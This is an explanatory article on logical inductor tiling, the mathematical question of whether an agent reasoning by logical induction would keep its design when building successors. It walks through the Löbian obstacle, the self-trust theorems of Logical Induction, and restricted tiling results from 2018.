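# Logical inductor tiling: can an agent that reasons by logical induction trust successors that reason the same way?

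## Trusting a successor: from formal proof to logical induction (2013 to 2016)

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. Logical inductor tiling is the problem of whether an agent that uses such probabilities to choose its actions would keep its own way of reasoning if it could rewrite it. The problem belongs to the mathematical theory of rational agents, and most of the work on it comes from people in or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. They came to it by considering the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, argues that such systems may come to far surpass human intelligence, so the first system's reasoning about its later versions needs to be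 reliable.

An agent that can edit its own code, or build another agent to carry on its work, has to decide what kind of reasoner comes next. The agent making this decision is the predecessor, and the later agent is the successor, which is often the same agent a few days later. A design *tiles* if an agent built to it has no reason to depart from it when free to modify itself or build a successor. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Tiling agents theory*, compares such agents to repeating tiles on a plane.

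Many agent designs fail to tile. Suppose an agent prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would always take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. It can foresee that in 30 days it will take the $100, so it has a reason to act today to prevent that choice.

The question only makes sense in a fair environment, which rewards an agent for what it does, regardless of how it decided. If somebody pays a million dollars to every agent whose source code begins with the letter Q, nearly every agent has a reason to rewrite itself, however well it reasons. The second requirement is the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, that trust in a successor must not depend on predicting its particular actions. A person who could predict every move of a chess program would already play as well as the program. Its programmer can expect it to win without knowing how, and an agent needs this kind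 of trust in its successor.

A design also needs a rule for turning beliefs into choices. Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the action with the best causal effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on taking each action and picks the one that would be the best news. Updateless decision theory (UDT) picks the action the agent would have committed to before observing anything. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, list decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection as separate problems, but tiling with a logical inductor raises all three at once.

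### The Löbian obstacle

The first agents that anyone studied in this light acted on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents whose decision systems approve the construction of very similar agents, and found that the most straightforward way of doing this fails. Fix a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The agent acts only when it has found a proof in T that the action is safe, and it is now considering a successor that follows the same rule. The trouble arises like this:

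1. The predecessor cannot list the successor's actions in advance, so it needs a general argument. Whatever the successor does, it will first have found a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. To approve, the predecessor must get from "T proves that the action is safe" to "the action is safe". It has no particular proof to check, so it needs the rule "if T proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ that might come up.
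3. The predecessor itself reasons in T. So T has to prove every instance of that rule.
4. Löb's theorem, a result of 1955, states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.
5. T therefore proves every such φ, including "0 = 1" and "setting fire to the laboratory is safe". Its proofs are now worthless.

A predecessor can get around this by reasoning in a stronger theory than its successor, one with an added axiom that T's theorems are true. But that successor can in turn trust only a successor with a still weaker theory, so the theories weaken with each generation and the agents do not tile.

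Some proof-based constructions avoid this obstacle. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, gets a simple program to accept itself by weakening the definition of a "good" successor. A good successor must behave well and accept only successors that are provably good, so the predecessor needs to know only that a proof will exist when each new successor appears. Payor calls the trick brittle and notes that others had proposed it 13 years earlier.

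*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. The probabilistic counterpart of "T proves φ" is "the system gives φ a probability of at least 0.9". If Löb's theorem had a direct analogue, any system that proves "if I give φ a probability of at least 0.9, then φ" would also prove φ. This fails when φ is "0 = 1". The system proves that 0 ≠ 1, gives that sentence a probability close to 1, and can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It can therefore prove that it does not give "0 = 1" a probability of at least 0.9. An if-then sentence is true whenever its condition is false, so the system also proves "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", but it does not prove that 0 = 1.

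An ordinary theory cannot make the same move because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove that it never proves "0 = 1". The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on the fact that if T proves something, T proves that it proves it. A probabilistic reasoner has only an approximate version of this property. If it gives a sentence a probability of 0.9, it can be sure that the probability is above any given number less than 0.9, such as 0.8999, but it cannot eliminate the gap entirely, as the proof requires.

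Armstrong removed an objection but did not construct an agent or, as Demski and colleagues point out, give a positive tiling result. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), a post on the probabilistic framework behind Armstrong's observation, lists what was still missing: a version of the theory that a computer could in principle run, and a worked-through self-modifying agent that uses it.

### Prices and traders

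*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about those probabilities. Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about what follows from the axioms. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner with limited time needs to be able to give it a probability of about 10 per cent until it has worked out the digit.

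A logical inductor sets prices in a market. On each day n, it posts a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A slow theorem-prover releases a few more theorems every day. A trader is a strategy that places buy and sell orders based on the day number and the price history. Only efficiently computable (e.c.) traders count, meaning those that can compute each day's strategy in time polynomial in the day number.

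If the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. It would risk a few dollars until the theorem-prover proved the sentence, and then gain 50 cents every day. The definition of exploitation generalizes this case. Each day, the trader's holdings are valued in every way that is still consistent with the theorems released so far. The trader exploits the market if these valuations never drop below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable (e.c.) trader exploits.

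Traders' orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Without this restriction, a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. At any price under 50 cents it is true and everyone should buy, and at 50 cents or more it is false and everyone should sell. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between, and the inductor's price for sentences like this converges to 50 cents. The existence proof also relies on continuity. Garrabrant and colleagues put all e.c. traders on budgets, combine them into one giant trader, and on each day n search for prices at which that trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The procedure is computable but far too slow to be practical.

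An inductor that meets the criterion can learn patterns before anyone can check them. Let φ_1, φ_2, … be an e.c. sequence of theorems, which means that a program can write down the nth sentence quickly, though proving it may take far longer. Then P_n(φ_n) ≃ 1, where ≃ (asymptotically equal) means that the gap between the two sides goes to zero as the days pass. If a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor learns to expect one of these outputs from the nth run by day n, perhaps centuries before the run finishes.

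Agents care about amounts as well as truths, so the theory also needs expectations. A logically uncertain variable (LUV) is a quantity defined by a formula that provably picks out exactly one value; here the value always lies between 0 and 1. One tenth of the 87,653rd digit of π is an example. The inductor's expectation of a LUV X on day n is

E_n(X) = (1/n) · [P_n(X > 0) + P_n(X > 1/n) + … + P_n(X > (n−1)/n)].

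If on day 4 the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the expectation of X is their average, 2.4/4 = 0.6. The number of thresholds grows by one each day.

### Expecting today what one will expect later

The inductor's own future prices are the outputs of a computation, so they are LUVs too, and the inductor can have expectations about them. Let f(n) be some day later than n, given by a rule that is not too slow to compute, and let X_1, X_2, … be an e.c. sequence of LUVs. The central result on belief self-trust, theorem 4.12.1 of *Logical Induction*, is

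E_n(X_n) ≃ E_n(E_f(n)(X_n)).

The inductor's current expectation of X_n matches what it expects its later expectation to be. Classical probability theory guarantees something similar for a reasoner who learns from observation, and the theorem extends this to one who learns by thinking longer.

An example shows why it has to hold. Suppose the price of a sentence is 0.70 today and will predictably be 0.80 on day f(n). A trader can buy one share now for 70 cents and sell it then for 80, making 10 cents whether the sentence is true or false. If the trader waits for each sale before buying again, it never has more than 70 cents at risk, and if such opportunities keep appearing, its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so the opportunities must eventually stop.

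The theorem also covers the usual case, in which nobody can predict the later price exactly. Suppose X_n costs 70 cents today and the market's expected later price for it is 80 cents. The trader buys X_n for 70 cents and sells, for 80 cents, a promise to pay the later price, which leaves it with 10 cents. If the later price is 35 cents, the trader sells X_n for 35 cents and pays 35 cents on the promise. The two amounts match at any later price, up to an error that vanishes because a logical inductor learns its own current prices.

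Theorem 4.12.2 is the special case for probabilities: P_n(φ_n) ≃ E_n(P_f(n)(φ_n)). Theorem 4.12.3 is stronger and matters more for decisions. It lets the later day's prices determine how much weight a case gets:

E_n(X_n · w_f(n)) ≃ E_n(E_f(n)(X_n) · w_f(n)),

where w_f(n) is a weight between 0 and 1 that an efficient, continuous rule computes from the price history. If the weight is near 1 when the later expectation exceeds 0.7 and near 0 otherwise, the theorem states roughly that, in the cases where the inductor is going to value a bundle of goods at more than 70 cents, it already values the bundle at whatever it will think then.

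The last of the four, theorem 4.12.4, carries the name Self-Trust. Write 1(φ) for the LUV that equals 1 if φ is true and 0 if not, and let I_n be a soft switch that rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the later price P_f(n)(φ_n) climbs past a threshold p_n. Then

E_n(1(φ_n) · I_n) ≳ p_n · E_n(I_n),

where ≳ means that any shortfall of the left side goes to zero. Loosely, if one asks the inductor how likely φ is, given that it will later think φ more than 95 per cent likely, it answers with at least 0.95, even if it now thinks φ improbable.

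The switch must be soft. Let φ_n be the sentence "on day f(n) my price will be below 0.5". Anyone told that the later price will be 0.5 or more knows that φ_n is false, and should ignore the later self's opinion of it. A logical inductor does this when the condition is sharp. When the condition is slightly blurred, such as "extremely close to 0.5", it again gives φ_n a probability of roughly 0.5. It can therefore trust its later beliefs without having to trust them on sentences designed to make them wrong.

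Suppose an agent can fix action a or action b today, or leave the choice to its later self, which will take whichever then looks better. Today it expects a payoff of 0.5 from each. It thinks that further computing will move the two estimates to 0.8 and 0.2, but has no idea which action will get the 0.8. Fixing an action looks worth 0.5 and waiting looks worth 0.8, so the agent seems to have no reason to interfere with its later self's choice. Theorem 4.12.3 would more or less make this argument for tiling sound if both payoffs were ordinary LUVs, with values that do not depend on what the agent does. The weight in the theorem would then be near 1 when the later self picks a and near 0 when it picks b.

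But an agent sees only the payoff of the action it takes. A bet on what the other action would have earned is never settled, so traders have a hard time correcting its price. *Logical Induction* does not address this problem. Its algorithm is, in the paper's words, "not a decision-making algorithm", and does not even choose what to think about. Trusting one's later beliefs does not by itself imply preferring one's later choices, and Eisenstat's 2018 theorem derives the second from the first only in a restricted case.

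The other difficulty is that an agent decides whether to rewrite itself on a particular day, and the theorems guarantee nothing about any particular day. Fifty of the 10-cent opportunities above would earn a trader $5, which the criterion permits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that you can overwrite a logical inductor's prices with any numbers, on any finite number of days, and still have a logical inductor. Such an inductor may expect, for its first million days, that its later self will be wrong about everything. Its prices would eventually recover, but an agent that acted on this belief and replaced itself on day 1,000 would be gone before they did.

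## The restricted theorem of June 2018 and what blocks a general one

On 14 June 2018 a researcher writing as Diffractor published a theorem that derives an agent's trust in its later choices from trust in its later beliefs, but only when the rival algorithms are weak. Diffractor credits the theorem to "Sam", the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, and added an account of nine obstacles to a general result. The theorem concerns an agent that could hand its decisions to another algorithm, B, for a few days, and gives conditions under which the agent eventually sees nothing to gain by doing so.

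Every day the agent takes action 0 or action 1. A utility function U assigns the whole infinite sequence of actions a number between 0 and 1. U is computable and continuous, meaning here that a long enough initial sequence of actions determines the utility to any desired accuracy. The agent consists of a logical inductor and a choice rule. Each day it compares "take 0 today, then carry on as myself" with "take 1 today, then carry on as myself" and picks the one with higher expected utility, choosing 0 if they tie.

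Eisenstat's inductor, unlike the standard one, gives its traders the list of the agent's past actions. They need it because those actions depend on the inductor's prices, which no efficiently computable trader has time to compute. By day 31 there are about a billion possible lists, and a trader that can't identify the real one can't bet on the agent's actual situation.

### Rescaling the utility

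Continuity makes later actions matter less and less. Suppose half of all utility depends on the first day's action, a quarter on the second day's, an eighth on the third day's, and so on. From day 21 onwards, all the remaining choices together are worth less than a millionth of the total. A tiling theorem stated on this scale would be true but worthless, because the theorems about logical inductors hold only up to differences that go to zero. The agent would come to rate its own choices as equal to anybody's, including those of an algorithm that always picks the worse action.

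The remedy is to magnify the stakes each day. Let p be the agent's actual past, let "self" stand for carrying on with its own procedure, and let δ(t) be an easily computed upper limit on how much the choices from day t onwards can still change the utility. The rescaled utility of a plan x on day t is

R_t(x) = [U(p, x) − U(p, self) + δ(t)] / 2δ(t).

This always lies between 0 and 1. The agent's own course scores 1/2, and a plan scores more than 1/2 only if it would do better. In the example, δ(t) can be 2^(1−t). If the agent was going to take the better action, switching to the worse one for a day scores 1/4, whether on day 3 or day 3,000. But if the limit δ(t) shrinks more slowly than the true stakes, the differences between scores again shrink toward zero.

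The formula above corrects two errors in the one Diffractor posted. The posted formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would give the worse action the higher score. It also compares each plan with one that differs only in today's action, but comparing longer plans requires a single baseline. The corrected version fits Diffractor's description of the rescaling as just a shift and stretch of U.

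### What the theorem states

The theorem depends on a distinction between abstract and concrete actions. "Whatever my procedure outputs today" is an abstract action, and "0" is a concrete one. If the procedure will output 0, the two are the same action, but an inductor that has not yet worked out the output can value them differently.

The premise is that these two values converge, even when the agent's recent actions were not the ones it would have chosen. Fix a number c, and replace the agent's last few actions, up to c of them, with any others. The expected utility of "whatever I do now" must then be asymptotically equal to the expected utility of the particular action the agent would choose after that altered past. This must hold for all 2^c ways of altering the past, and some e.c. function must bound how slowly the gaps close. For example, if the agent thinks its best action is worth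 0.7, it must in the limit also think that "whatever I do now" is worth 0.7, whether or not its last few actions were replaced.

Given that premise, for every e.c. algorithm B that outputs a 0 or a 1 each day,

E_t[R_t(self)] ≳ E_t[R_t(B from day t to day t + c, then self)].

Any advantage the agent sees in letting B choose for c steps therefore shrinks to nothing or turns negative, even on the magnified scale.

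### How the proof works

The argument for a single day has three steps. By the premise, the agent values "whatever I do today" the same as the concrete action it will take. By the choice rule, it values that action at least as highly as the one B would take. Because B is quick to run, the inductor values "B's action" the same as "1" if B outputs 1. The agent therefore rates its own choice at least as highly as B's, up to a vanishing error.

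The proof then extends this one day at a time. To get from one day of B to two, start with the plan "B today, then myself" and compare it with "B today and tomorrow, then myself":

1. By theorem 4.12.1, the agent's expectation for "B today, then myself" matches what it expects tomorrow's expectation to be.
2. Replace "B's action today" with the concrete action, say 1. Tomorrow's expectation is now about a past that ends in 1.
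3. By the premise, after such a past, tomorrow's expectation for "whatever I do" matches its expectation for the concrete action the agent would then choose.
4. By the choice rule, that action looks at least as good tomorrow as the one B would take.
5. Turn B's concrete actions back into "B today and tomorrow", and use theorem 4.12.1 again to return to today's expectation.

The agent rates its own course at least as highly as one day of B, and one day of B at least as highly as two. Repeating the argument extends the comparison to c days of B. Beyond c days, the altered past is longer than the premise allows, so step 3 fails.

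The proof has a weakness wherever it replaces an abstract action with a concrete one inside a later expectation. Today's inductor has to expect the later gap to be small, and it isn't enough that the gap goes to zero. Theorem 4.8.10 of *Logical Induction*, which carries such facts back to the present, applies to limits that an e.c. sequence can specify in advance. For B's actions, Diffractor argues that a trader could make unlimited money from a gap that closed as slowly as 1/t, but acknowledges not having checked this rigorously. The argument looks incomplete. If the gap were 2/t on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and zero on all other days, a trader who bought one share on each of those days would make $2 in total, which an inductor can afford to lose.

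Diffractor saw no clear argument of this kind for the agent's own later action, and so put the speed limit into the premise. The general theory does not guarantee such a limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function limits how long a logical inductor takes to become confident of each theorem, though particular gaps may still close at a known rate. Diffractor's proof also got little public scrutiny where it appeared. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an index of posts on the subject, lists it as having no comments.

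Even if every step is sound, the theorem is narrow. Nine obstacles to generalizing it appear when one tries to relax some part of the proof.

### A utility function that takes actions as its input

U is a formula that accepts any sequence of actions, so the inductor can plug in an action the agent did not take on an earlier day and compute what would have happened. Agents usually lack this kind of feedback.

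An agent without such a formula has to condition on its actions, and *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives an example where this fails. The agent chooses between 5 and 10, and its utility is a tenth of the number it picks. One trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the agent's utility will be 0 if it takes 10. The agent therefore takes 5. Bets conditional on taking 10 are then void, so the trader loses nothing. The same thing happens the next day, and the agent can go on taking 5 forever. In Eisenstat's setting the trader would lose its money, because anyone can compute U for the sequence with a 10 in it.

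Conditioning has another defect, which gets worse as the plan gets longer. An expectation conditional on a sequence of actions is a fraction whose denominator is the probability of that sequence. Suppose the agent takes an unusual action 1 per cent of the time. Three such actions in a row have a probability of one in a million, so an error of one in a million in the numerator changes the result by 1, the entire range of the utility. Garrabrant and colleagues had already met a mild form of this problem. An inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works might assign a probability of 0.01 to a sentence and 0.12 to its conjunction with another, which gives a conditional probability of 1,200 per cent, so they cap conditional probabilities at 1.

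The formula avoids both problems, but it makes the agent a causal decision theorist. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take just that box and leave an open box containing $1,000. The inductor recomputes past rounds with a different action but the same prediction, so taking both boxes always comes out $1,000 ahead. The agent therefore learns to take both, and the closed box is empty because the predictor anticipated this choice.

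This matters for tiling because an agent that expects others to predict its successor has a reason to build a successor that leaves the $1,000 behind, and so to give up its own design. Diffractor concedes that the setting excludes by assumption most of the decision problems in which tiling would be interesting, especially those where an agent does better by ignoring what it has observed.

### Losing track of oneself

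Giving the traders a list of past actions hides a difficulty about how an agent refers to its own situation. A logical inductor does not select which sentences to reason about, so the sentence describing the agent's own world is guaranteed a good price only if the traders can easily write it down.

An agent can describe its past without the list, as "whatever this program did", but only until the program changes. After a rewrite, the description still refers to the old program while the new one chooses the actions, so the agent no longer computes the utility of what it is doing. To keep the description correct whatever the agent becomes, Diffractor defines the past through the chain of successors, in which the first agent chooses the first action, the agent it turns into chooses the second, and so on.

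Forgetting is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent remembers its last three actions exactly, summarizes everything earlier as "I acted like myself", and is considering five days of B. By the fifth day, its later self will have forgotten the first days of B and will assume it was acting normally then, so it will estimate the value of a past in which B took over later than it really did. That estimate may be sensible, but it is for a different past, so the agent can't carry it back to today in step 5. The proof now reaches only about as far as the agent's exact memory, however large c is. In general, an agent can't safely defer to a later self that will predictably have forgotten something the agent knows now.

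### Only rivals that the agent can simulate

The restriction on B weakens the theorem most as a result about tiling. Step 2 replaces "B's action" with a 0 or a 1, and the agent can do this only if it can work out B's actions beforehand. B must therefore be much simpler than the agent. It can't consult the inductor's future prices, because the agent doesn't know them yet. Diffractor points out that B can't even respond to its surroundings, since predicting B would then require simulating those surroundings too.

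This excludes the successors the question was about. A later version of the agent, or a new agent of the same design, chooses using prices that its predecessor can't compute in advance. Eisenstat's theorem therefore falls short of the Vingean principle, since it covers only rivals whose every move the agent can predict. In chess, the theorem would imply that a program won't hand its game over to a fixed list of moves, but it wouldn't cover a program deciding whether to hand over to another of equal strength.

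Step 3 has the same problem with the agent's own later choice. The proof replaces "whatever I do tomorrow" with the specific best action that tomorrow's self would pick. Diffractor finds this worrying because an agent should be able to value its future freedom to choose without translating it into specific actions. Diffractor also suspects that any proof that compares the agent's actions with a rival's day by day will be too weak for the general case.

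### Pasts that never happened, and an environment that punishes

The premise amounts to assuming that the agent is competent in situations it has never faced. Without deliberate experiments, logical inductors are good at judging the results of what they usually do and poor at judging anything else. The inductor can use U to recompute the payoff of a given list of actions, but the premise also concerns how the agent would choose, and what it would expect, after days when B had been in charge. If B has never been in charge, the agent has no record of such days to learn from.

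Rewriting one's own code is an extreme case of this. An agent that wrongly believes a certain rewrite would be disastrous will never try it, so it will never discover the mistake. If it instead wrongly believes the rewrite would be very good, it discovers the mistake too late, because a different program is by then making the decisions.

The premise can also fail when the agent's past is entirely its own. An environment could simulate the agent, then give utility 0 for the action the agent is going to take and 1 for the other. The expected utility of "whatever I do" is 0, and the inductor learns this. It also recomputes earlier days and finds that the action not taken would always have given 1. If the agent leaned towards action 0, action 1 would look better and the agent would switch, so its beliefs settle where each action has about a 50 per cent chance of being the one it takes. Each concrete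 action therefore has expected utility 1/2, and the gap between that and the 0 expected from "whatever I do" never closes. The price of the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" settles at 50 cents for the same reason.

In *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (August 2018), Diffractor restated this case as a game of matching pennies against a powerful predictor, and noted that an agent using evidential decision theory avoids the contradiction. Such an agent expects 0 from heads, 0 from tails and 0 from playing, so its abstract and concrete values agree, but it still loses every round.

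An agent in this environment has a reason to rewrite itself. The environment goes on simulating the old code, so a new program that does the opposite of the old one gets 1 every time. The environment is unfair, so this doesn't count against the agent's design, but it shows that fairness has to be a separate assumption, even though U takes only actions as input. Diffractor points out in the discussion of the August post that an environment of this form can still contain a hard-wired copy of the agent's decision procedure and penalize whatever that copy selects.

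### The receding island

The last obstacle is that c is fixed. A successor usually takes over for good, so ideally c would grow, with the agent on day t trusting itself for t further steps. But a longer stretch brings in more altered pasts, and the abstract and concrete values have to converge for each of them. Even if the gap between the two values eventually closes for every altered past, the gaps may not all be small on the same day. Suppose one new gap is added every day, and the nth closes on day 2^n. On day 1,000 there would be a thousand gaps, and only nine of them would have closed.

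Diffractor compares the agent to a swimmer looking at a distant, receding island. The swimmer is convinced that anyone who just kept swimming would get there, but also believes that at every stroke there is a small chance of deciding, for some unknown reason, to drown instead. If the swim takes enough strokes, the swimmer stays on land, although swimming all the way would have been better. "Just keep swimming" corresponds to B, a simple plan that the agent should be able to match. The agent fails to match it because it isn't sure enough of its own future choices. Diffractor remarks that people have the same problem.

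Suppose, as a made-up example, that on day t each step of the proof introduces an error of 1/t in the rescaled utility, which runs from 0 to 1. On day 1,000, trusting oneself for 10 steps gives a total error of 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, which hardly matters. Trusting oneself for 1,000 steps gives a total error of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which is the whole scale, so the theorem's inequality no longer rules anything out. By day 1,000,000 the error for 10 steps falls to 0.00001, but the error for a million steps is still 1, so waiting doesn't help if the horizon grows in proportion to t.

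## The attempt of August 2018 to trust a successor one step at a time

Eight weeks after posting Eisenstat's theorem, Diffractor published *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. Its argument is more general: it has no fixed horizon c and does not need the agent to know today what its rivals will do tomorrow. LessWrong lists Diffractor as the author, though people sometimes credit Abram Demski. Diffractor hoped that readers would give the proof "a good kicking", and two of them asked for a statement of the result before the proof.

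Each day an agent picks an action and a successor, which may be a continuation of itself. Under four assumptions, an agent that picks the pair with the highest expected utility (a maximizer) never strictly prefers a successor that is not a maximizer. If maximizers also break ties in favour of maximizers, a maximizer on the first day will be followed only by maximizers.

A policy here is a program that takes no input and outputs an action together with the policy to run next. Starting a policy therefore sets off a chain of successors that fixes every later action. Let U(p, x, s) be the utility of the past actions p, followed by action x today, followed by whatever the chain starting from policy s does. On day n the maximizer chooses x and s to make

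E_n[U(p, x, s) | a_n = x]

as large as possible, where a_n is its own action that day and s comes from a limited list of policies. Conditioning on the action makes this an EDT agent. The expectations could come from a logical inductor, but the argument works for any source that meets the assumptions.

Before choosing, the agent works out what it did the day before. It also runs every policy from the previous day's list, notes each one's move, and adds each one's successor to the new list. Finally, it goes through the tiling proof itself.

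### What the argument assumes

As in Eisenstat's theorem, abstract and concrete expected utility must agree, but here they must be exactly equal, and the concrete one is conditional on the agent taking that action. Diffractor thinks a logical inductor probably meets this condition in the limit. If the two differed, a trader could buy the cheaper bet and sell the other, since both are provably worth the same once the agent acts. A CDT agent fails the condition in matching pennies against a predictor. A commenter added that an ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards, would meet it, because it would come to believe that its choice causes the predictor's response. This holds only if its starting beliefs don't make some action look too bad ever to try.

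The environment must also be fair, meaning that the agent's estimate of a given course of action doesn't change when the agent learns which action it takes. Suppose the agent values "left, then policy s" at 0.6, but at only 0.2 once it assumes that it goes left itself. Another policy that makes the same moves then looks better to the agent than its own, so it has a reason to hand over control to that policy. One commenter thought the fairness assumption was redundant, since U takes only actions as input. After Diffractor gave an example of an environment with a built-in predictor, the commenter restated the assumption as a requirement that the agent's uncertainty about U's output be uncorrelated with certain facts about which actions policies choose. Fairness therefore depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its environment, and no theorem about logical inductors guarantees it.

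Fairness isn't enough if another policy knows something the agent doesn't. Diffractor's example is an environment that rewards the hamster dance. Suppose the agent is 80 per cent sure that the next step is to move its left arm, while another policy knows the whole dance. The agent expects 0.8 of the reward for that step if it moves its left arm, and all of it if it hands over control. But if it can compute the other policy's next move in time, it can make that move itself and get the same reward without handing over. Diffractor calls this "strategy stealing".

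The argument therefore assumes that, for every policy on today's list except the maximizer, tomorrow's maximizer will know the policy's move and have its successor available. This depends on the agent's computing power and its list of policies, and logical induction doesn't guarantee it. Diffractor restricts the list to programs that will halt in a reasonable time and lets it grow. A commenter objected that every program on such a list might be far from optimal, and suggested searching over sequences of actions instead. If the choices after day 20 can change the utility by less than a millionth, an agent with two options each day can find a nearly perfect sequence by checking the roughly one million possibilities for the first 20 days. No similar shortcut exists for programs, and Diffractor did not answer the point about bad lists. The theorem compares the maximizer only with the policies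 on its list, so an agent with a poor list could tile and still do badly.

The remaining assumption is conditional trust in one's later expectations:

E_n[E_(n+1)(U) | φ] = E_n[U | φ].

Diffractor calls this "emphatically false in general". For example, let φ be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and let U be 1 if φ is true and 0 if not. Supposing φ, today's agent expects a utility of 1. If tomorrow's self still hasn't computed the digit, it will expect 0.1 whatever the digit is, so the two sides are 0.1 and 1. Both sides are 1 if tomorrow's self will have computed it. In the proof, φ is "my action today is x", which tomorrow's self checks before it chooses anything.

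### The dispute over conditional trust

Diffractor at first found it "extremely plausible" that conditional trust holds when the later self is certain to give φ a probability of 1 if φ is true and not otherwise, but didn't know whether logical inductors achieve this. A commenter replied that they don't. If φ is true but undecidable, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute it, a logical inductor never becomes certain of it, even in the limit. The commenter proposed a different equation, with the condition inside the later expectation:

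E_n[E_(n+1)(U | φ)] = E_n[U | φ].

In the digit example this works even if tomorrow's self hasn't computed anything, because it too supposes φ and so expects 1.

Diffractor answered that the proof can't use this version. Today's agent supposes that it takes action x and then asks what tomorrow's self will expect after seeing x, so the condition has to stay outside. Undecidable sentences don't matter here either, because the agent always finds out which action it took. The commenter pointed out that it has to find out by the later day, not just eventually. Diffractor agreed, but later in the thread reported losing some confidence in conditional trust "for all conditionals" and promised to work out where it fails, though the thread ends without that explanation.

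Theorem 4.12.3 of *Logical Induction* suggests one place to look. It allows today's inductor to weight cases by tomorrow's price for φ. If φ is settled by tomorrow, that price is 1 when φ is true and 0 when it is false, so the theorem gives roughly

E_n[U · 1(φ)] ≃ E_n[E_(n+1)(U) · 1(φ)].

Dividing both sides by today's probability of φ turns them into conditional expectations. When that probability is small, as with long sequences of actions, the division magnifies any remaining gap. Conditional trust is therefore reasonable for actions the agent often takes, but the theorem gives little support for it for actions the agent rarely takes.

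### The proof

Suppose that today the agent finds an action x and a non-maximizing successor B that together look strictly better than any pair with the maximizer as successor. In particular, "x, then B" looks better than "x, then the maximizer". The agent now supposes that it takes x and considers tomorrow:

1. If B were in charge tomorrow, it would make some move b and hand over to its own successor, B′. By strategy stealing, tomorrow's maximizer knows b and has B′ on its list, so it could choose exactly that pair.
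2. It chooses the pair it rates highest. Its choice therefore has at least as high an expected utility, given that it makes that choice, as b followed by B′ has, given that it takes b.
3. Because abstract and concrete values agree, tomorrow's expectation for its choice equals its expectation for "whatever I do from now on".
4. Because the environment is fair, "given that I take b" can be dropped from the other side. Since tomorrow's self has computed b, it values b followed by B′ the same as "whatever B does from now on".
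5. Tomorrow's self will therefore expect at least as much from the maximizer as from B. Today's agent can prove this in advance, so by conditional trust it must expect the same today, given that it takes x.

This contradicts the starting assumption that B looked strictly better.

The argument comes much closer to the Vingean principle than Eisenstat's theorem did. Today's agent needs to know only that the maximizer will choose what it then rates highest, and to trust those ratings. It can do this without knowing what the maximizer will do tomorrow. Proof-based agents had trouble with the step from "my successor has proved that this is safe" to "this is safe" because of Löb's theorem. Here, conditional trust replaces that step, using expectations instead of proofs.

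B's moves can also be unknown today, as long as tomorrow's self can compute them. But this condition still excludes rivals as powerful as the maximizer. An agent that could hand over to a copy of itself on a much faster computer can't run that copy's calculations in time to imitate its moves, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the agent should hand over. Diffractor concedes that the maximizer is clearly more powerful than all the other policies it faces.

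Step 3 has a gap. The stated assumption justifies replacing only the abstract action with a concrete one, but the maximizer also chooses a successor. Diffractor argues by analogy that "whatever I turn into" should be worth the same as the particular successor the agent picks. This is a further assumption about self-modification, which the theorem is supposed to explain.

Another problem with step 5 is that today's agent has to prove what tomorrow's expectations will be. It can do this only if it can prove that the assumptions will hold tomorrow. A logical inductor's guarantees concern the limit, so the agent can't use them to prove that two of its prices will be equal on a particular day.

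### Why limits are not enough

Diffractor calls the proof unsatisfactory because it relies on exact equalities, which logical inductors reach only in the limit. If each "equal" were replaced with "asymptotically equal", the theorem would show only that no rival looks better by more than an error that shrinks over time. That would limit how much the agent expects to gain by abandoning its design, but wouldn't show that the agent keeps it, because a maximizer hands control to any successor it values even slightly more than itself. If on day 1,000 it values itself at 0.7000 and B at 0.7001, it chooses B, and the chain of maximizers ends.

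The problem of shrinking stakes from June would also return. An exact comparison works however small the stakes are, but an approximate one would again need some form of rescaling.

### Exploration

An agent explores when it occasionally takes a random action to see what happens. This breaks step 2 of Diffractor's argument, because the agent no longer always takes the action it rates highest. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent takes the worse one 2 per cent of the time to explore. It values its own future behaviour at 0.98 and a policy of always taking the better action at 1, so it has a reason to replace itself with a version that doesn't explore. Diffractor compares this to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI is optimal according to its own starting beliefs, but stops being optimal by that standard if exploration is added.

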